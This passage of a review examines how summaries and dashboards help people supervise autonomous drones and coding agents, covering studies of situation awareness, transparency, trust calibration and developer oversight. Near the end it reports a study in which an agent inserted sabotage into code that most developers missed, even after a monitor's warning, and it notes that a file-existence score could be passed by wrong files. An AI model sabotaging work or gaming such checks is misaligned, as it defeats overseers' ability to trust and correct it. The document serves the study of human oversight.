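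Suh and colleagues measured what people thought of the tools, and note that this doesn't show whether anyone judged the research more accurately. Their participants reviewed finished runs, whereas someone supervising a live agent sees a tree that is still growing, in which a deferred branch may become the main one a minute later.

### If nobody opens the links

Readers see linked material only if they open the link, and people who review an agent's work read selectively even when they have time. Before the Atlas study, 13 of the 14 participants said they normally skim and focus on what looks important, and only two read an agent's outputs from beginning to end.

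After the study, six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. Most stayed in the chat window and didn't discover the alternative views of papers and findings on their own. They had all had a tutorial on Atlas before the main study, so lack of instruction doesn't fully explain this. Some used the tree well, including the participant who found the missing dataset. But that person had to look beyond a summary that showed no sign of a problem, and we can't expect every reader to do that. Suh and colleagues suggest that the chat should direct people to a suitable view when they ask a question.

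Readers may also need to open more than one link. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned agents' completed runs into diagrams of connected steps and gave them to 20 regular users of AI agents. In some runs the agent had made a mistake, and in others the user's instructions were at fault. The diagrams helped people understand the runs and detect errors, but checking succeeded mainly when people compared several sources of evidence. Careful people may both compare more sources and find more errors, so this result doesn't show that adding links would make people more careful.

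A fact that would change what the supervisor does should be in the summary itself, because the supervisor may not open a link. If they open any given link 30 per cent of the time, they will see a fact that takes two clicks to reach only 9 per cent of the time. The true rates will vary with the reader and the wording of the link.

The wording matters because it may be all that the supervisor reads. "*Details*" gives no reason to click. "*Could not retrieve the dataset*" gives a reason, and it also informs the person who doesn't click. By these standards, the drone's summary at 14:13 could read as follows, with the links in italics:

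"The drone is *flying home* with the survey *unfinished* because its *charge is low*. It should land at 14:22, but *someone is standing on the landing spot* and the drone can wait for only about seven minutes."

The supervisor can act on this summary without opening any links. The helicopter's pilot would still need the drone's height and route, which "flying home" links to. "Low charge" links to the gauge readings, for the technician and anyone who suspects the drone is underestimating its charge.

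## Whether summaries help the people who supervise

The drone's supervisor might not read the 14:13 summary until 14:20, or might spend so long on it that they miss a problem with another drone. A summary is usable only if it improves supervision. Supervisors who have it should notice trouble more often, understand it better and intervene in time. Reading it shouldn't overload them, and they should trust the system about as much as it deserves.

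Few studies measure more than one or two of these things. Many rely on people's own opinions of how well they did, which can be inaccurate.

### Freezing the screen to ask questions

Researchers usually measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the display and asks factual questions (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*). In a drone simulation frozen at 14:13, the researcher might ask where the drone is (perception), why it is flying home (comprehension) and when it will land (projection). The score is the share of correct answers.

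It is much easier to ask people how aware they felt. They can rate a statement such as "I knew what the drone was doing" from 1 to 7 after the task is over. Freezing the screen interrupts the task, and Paleja and colleagues warn that interruptions can distract people, raise their stress and make failure more likely.

The two measures can disagree because people can't allow for what they don't know they have missed. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the drone is flying home because it has finished the survey may feel fully informed and choose 7, but will answer the question about the reason incorrectly. Another, who has noticed that the charge is falling unusually fast, may feel uneasy and choose 4, but answer every question correctly. Many people who watched the robot video without the plan display seem to have made the first supervisor's mistake.

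Probes have weaknesses too. They test what people remember with the screen blank, whereas a working supervisor can look things up. They also cover only what the researcher thought to ask. If no question concerns the landing spot, a supervisor who hasn't noticed the person standing there can still get full marks. If the questions and the summary come from the same list of facts, a good score may show little more than that people read the summary.

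Neither measure shows whether people would act on what they know. To find out, researchers have to introduce faults and record how soon people notice, how they respond, and how often they intervene when nothing is wrong. The VISTA study included faults, but its participants only had to judge a recording.

### What a transparent display contains

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what an interface should offer so that people can understand an agent. Its model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, combines Endsley's levels of awareness with the beliefs, desires and intentions of BDI agents. The model has three levels, and the drone's summary contains something from each.

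| Level | What the display provides | In the drone's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | It is flying home with the survey unfinished |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | Its charge is low |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and the uncertainty | It should land at 14:22 |

The summary falls short at level 3 because it gives a single landing time with no margin of error.

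Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, and each builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues' levels describe what is on the display, so a display can skip a level. They think that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. For example, a supervisor with a minute to stop a drone from landing on someone doesn't need its battery history.

Chen and colleagues expect extra information to increase workload, because people have to read and process it. A display can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator. Reading "It can wait for about seven minutes" takes less effort than working out the time from a charge, a rate of use and a reserve.

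If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less, so transparency isn't expected to increase trust in every case. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong decision is called misuse, and overriding a right one is called disuse.

Researchers can't tell calibrated trust from habit by looking only at trust ratings or at how often people approve a system's decisions. Suppose two supervisors each review 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. One approves 86 of the right decisions and 4 of the wrong ones, while the other approves 81 and 9. Both approve 90 decisions, but the second supervisor approves right and wrong decisions at the same rate and might as well be choosing at random. To tell the two supervisors apart, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong.

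### Mixed results from experiments

The evidence on transparency is encouraging but uneven. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises it from three works, including a 2024 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir. Transparency tends to improve operators' situation awareness, their performance and how accurately they use automation. But attempts to validate the models behind it remain inconclusive, some displays have increased mental demands, and effects have varied between tasks. Richard and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make over-reliance worse, especially when they are hard to follow or merely make the system seem more plausible. Other explanations, such as those in Winikoff's study, have had little effect on trust.

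Richard and colleagues also report that when people supervise remotely or watch several things at once, the time they have to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than their experience. A rough warning at 14:11 may therefore help a supervisor more than a precise explanation at 14:20.

Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and performance in separate experiments, and the results show that the two can diverge widely. Both experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a computer-controlled teammate had to build a house from 89 parts. The teammate fetched materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

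In the awareness experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. Every two minutes the episode stopped for nine multiple-choice questions, three on each of Endsley's levels. Viewers always saw the game from both players' positions, and in one episode they saw only that. In another they also saw a short phrase giving the teammate's current decision, which is close to a minimal situation summary. In the third they also saw a decision tree, a diagram of the tests that led to the decision, with the active branch highlighted.

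Neither explanation improved perception, probably because the two views of the game already showed enough. Both improved comprehension, but only the tree clearly improved projection, which makes sense because it shows what the teammate would do if conditions changed. However, some comprehension questions were about which factors the teammate considered, and the tree displayed those factors. The stops also came at regular intervals, so viewers could prepare for them.

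In the performance experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of the game built the house with the teammate, once with each kind of display. The less skilled players finished faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The more skilled players were slower with explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these players could already predict a cooperative teammate, so the explanations only took up their attention. The more skilled players were also slower when the display included the teammate's guess about what the player was doing.

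The researchers divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices after noticing two clusters in how fast people built the house alone. The contrast between the groups is less certain because the split was unplanned and the groups were small. Experts and novices had similar opinions of their teammates, and on average they considered the one with the decision tree more intelligent and a better partner than the one without explanations. Someone choosing a display from a survey alone would therefore have picked one that gave novices no benefit and probably slowed experts down.

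These players were building a house, and every glance at the explanation took time away from that. A supervisor with ten drones has a similar problem, while one watching a single drone on a quiet flight has attention to spare. For the busier supervisor, a summary that repeats what an experienced person already expects may do more harm than good.

### Text or graphs in intensive care

A plain comparison of text with graphics comes from medicine. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009) describes BT-45, a program that summarises about 45 minutes of a baby's monitor readings, along with events such as drug doses and changes to equipment settings.

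In an experiment away from the ward, clinical staff made better decisions with summaries written by human experts than with graphs. Their decisions with BT-45's summaries were about as good as with graphs. BT-45 conveyed the timing of events less well than the experts did, and its text didn't form a good narrative.

The experiment measured decisions, which most studies of explanations for agents do not. It is good evidence that well-written text can be better than a graph, even for people who read such graphs at work. It also gives reason not to assume that text written by a program will help as much as text written by an expert.

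The result transfers only in part to autonomous systems. BT-45 described babies, who have no design documents or list of goals, so it never had to explain why a system had chosen an action. Each summary also covered a fixed period in the past, so it couldn't go out of date. Language models now write much smoother narratives than a program from 2009, so today's text might do better against graphs. But a smooth narrative can still get the order of events wrong. For example, "The wind rose and the drone turned back" suggests that the wind caused the turn, which can't be true if the drone turned first.

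A supervisor can use text and graphics together. MIRIAM, for example, offered both. A sentence can give the reasons while a graph or dial shows the numbers that keep changing.

### What developers do while an agent works

All these experiments made people look at the display. At work, people may be looking at something else.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, 16 of them several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never chose to read its reasoning as it worked. They put their effort into restricting the agent beforehand, planning with it, and reviewing the result.

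When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it through an indirect sign, such as an agent taking unusually long. Intervening was also difficult. One developer found that an agent didn't recover when redirected, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is the only remedy, an early warning mainly saves the time the agent would have wasted.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think people didn't watch their agents because the tasks they gave them were small and finished quickly. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company, so the pattern may not hold for longer tasks or other workplaces.

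More recent evidence points the same way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for up to about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages from these: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. In Teach, the developer sends the agent corrections, and in Update Assets, they revise the files that will guide it on future tasks.

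The framework adapts an older one by Thomas Sheridan for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan treated checking the result as part of monitoring, but these developers considered it a separate job. They also distinguished watching an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned other work and one watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, including one in which a developer described agents running for days without interruption. In an initial sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned Review and only 73 concerned Monitor. How often people write about a stage is a weak measure of how long they spend on it, and the researchers had selected discussions with many relevant passages. Still, it would be odd to design summaries only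 for people who watch the system continuously.

A supervisor who returns after 40 minutes needs to know what the agent is doing and what has changed. "It is waiting for an answer" is accurate but less useful than "It finished the search page at 10:20 and has been waiting since 10:31 for a decision about the old database." A supervisor reviewing finished work needs something closer to a debriefing.

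People who run several agents at once have the most trouble keeping up. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who did this regularly, most often with three agents. The participants kept missing the moments when an agent asked a question or hit an error, and would come back later to find it stuck. Several had made workarounds using text files, spare monitors and homemade dashboards.

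### Finding things faster in a recorded run

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people understand a run. AgentGUI draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. It also provides each agent's trace in several forms, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and results, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, and the files it produced.

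Eight people answered questions about two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard dashboard for the same kind of agent. In one run the agent had trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it had tried to improve the instructions for answering medical questions. People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, though one person's score of 50 per cent with the dashboard accounts for some of that difference. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

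The improvement in speed is convincing for such a small study. Each person used both displays, the researchers balanced the order, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the participants were a fairly uniform group, and the quiz asked questions with definite answers and told them where to look. So the study measured how quickly people can find a fact once they know they need it, whereas a supervisor's harder problem is to realise that something needs looking up. Also, the improvement came from the layout of the trace as a whole, so it can't be credited to written summaries.

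Zhao and colleagues tested an automatic manager, not people steering a live agent. The manager is a language model that compares the agent's work with the task and sends it back if something is missing. The task was to produce 15 files from a set of invented patient records. For one small model, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent. Such a manager may be useful when nobody is watching, but the score only recorded whether the files existed, so an agent could get full marks even if every file was wrong.

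### More work done, but no more control

ParallelPilot, the tool that Long and colleagues built after their interviews, is closer to a live situation summary. Before the agents start, it proposes which tasks can run together without conflict. While they work, a dashboard shows a card for each task with its status, the files the agent has touched and one line on what the agent is doing. A card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer. From the card, the developer can open a longer record of the session or the agent's own window.

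Sixteen developers used ParallelPilot on one small software project and ordinary tools on another. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. With ParallelPilot, the developers completed an average of 5.69 tasks, compared with 4.19 with ordinary tools, and completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute. They had an average of 3.25 agents running at the busiest point, compared with 2.31. After each project they rated statements from 1 to 7, some of which are shortened here.

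| Statement | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| I knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| I trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

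The improvements in noticing, overall progress and effort are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement in knowing what each agent was doing is borderline once the researchers correct for the number of statements they tested. The differences in control, successful intervention and trust could easily be due to chance, but a study of 16 people could also miss a modest improvement.

The unchanged trust rating isn't necessarily a failure. By Chen and colleagues' standard, trust should rise only if the agents deserve more of it, and the study didn't measure whether people were right to trust the output. Participants didn't have to review the code. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

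The awareness results are all self-ratings. Some are easier to believe than others, since a blinking yellow card is hard to miss. But people who felt they had a clear picture of overall progress could have been wrong, and nobody froze the screen to test what they knew.

It is also unclear how much the summaries contributed to the extra work people completed. ParallelPilot combined them with a planner, which may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, people whose understanding and planning of the tasks improved also tended to complete more of them, while those whose monitoring improved tended to *feel* more efficient. Long and colleagues rightly call this preliminary. Testing a version with the planner but no dashboard would help to settle how much the summaries contributed.

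Most of the participants were new to running agents in parallel, and 20 minutes is too short a time to forget what an agent was asked to do. Over a whole day, a dashboard might help more, but it might also do more harm if people gradually lose track of the work.

### Reading the summary instead of the work

Some participants had started to lose touch with the work within 20 minutes. One said they ended up "not thinking as hard". Another felt a tendency to keep moving forward and inspect less. Two explained that with their usual tools, they had to reconstruct what an agent was doing each time they switched windows, which reinforced their memory of it. ParallelPilot removed the need to do this, which left them somewhat less familiar with the work.

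These remarks point to the main objection to situation summaries, which is that a fluent account makes people feel informed, so they stop checking. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took several shortcuts when checking an agent's work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's own list of changes for anything odd. Some simply trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar technology. Developers could come to rely on a polished summary in the same way.

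Older research on automation also supports the objection. Richard and colleagues recount that people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and are then less prepared when it fails. By the same reasoning, people would learn not to check summaries that are almost always right.

Even an explicit warning may not stop people from accepting sabotaged work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor warned people, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code. The most common failing was that people barely reviewed the code.

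One argument for summaries is that people wouldn't check everything anyway. Long and colleagues quote measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An average adult reads about 5 a second. With three agents running, a supervisor who did nothing but read would get through about a twentieth of the output. Without a summary, supervisors would realistically skim haphazardly, and a summary can at least direct them to the parts most worth reading.

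Both arguments can be right. Suppose 20 agents are at work, four have gone wrong, and the supervisor has time to inspect five closely. If the supervisor picks five at random, they will find one of the four faults on average. Now suppose the summaries show signs of trouble for three of the faulty agents and two of the sound ones. If the supervisor inspects those five, they will find three faults. But they will miss the fourth faulty agent, whose summary looks fine and which would have had a one in four chance of being inspected under random selection.

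Summaries are worth having in this example, as long as the supervisor still makes the five inspections. The objection is strongest if the supervisor feels informed enough to skip them all. None of these studies shows which happens in practice. ParallelPilot's users finished sooner, but since they had no code to review, we can't tell whether they would have spent the spare minutes checking or starting more agents.

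To help catch faults that no summary reveals, a supervisor can reserve one of the five inspections for a randomly chosen agent whose summary looks fine. In the example, this finds about 2.5 faults on average instead of 3, but only the random inspection can show how often summaries that look fine are wrong.
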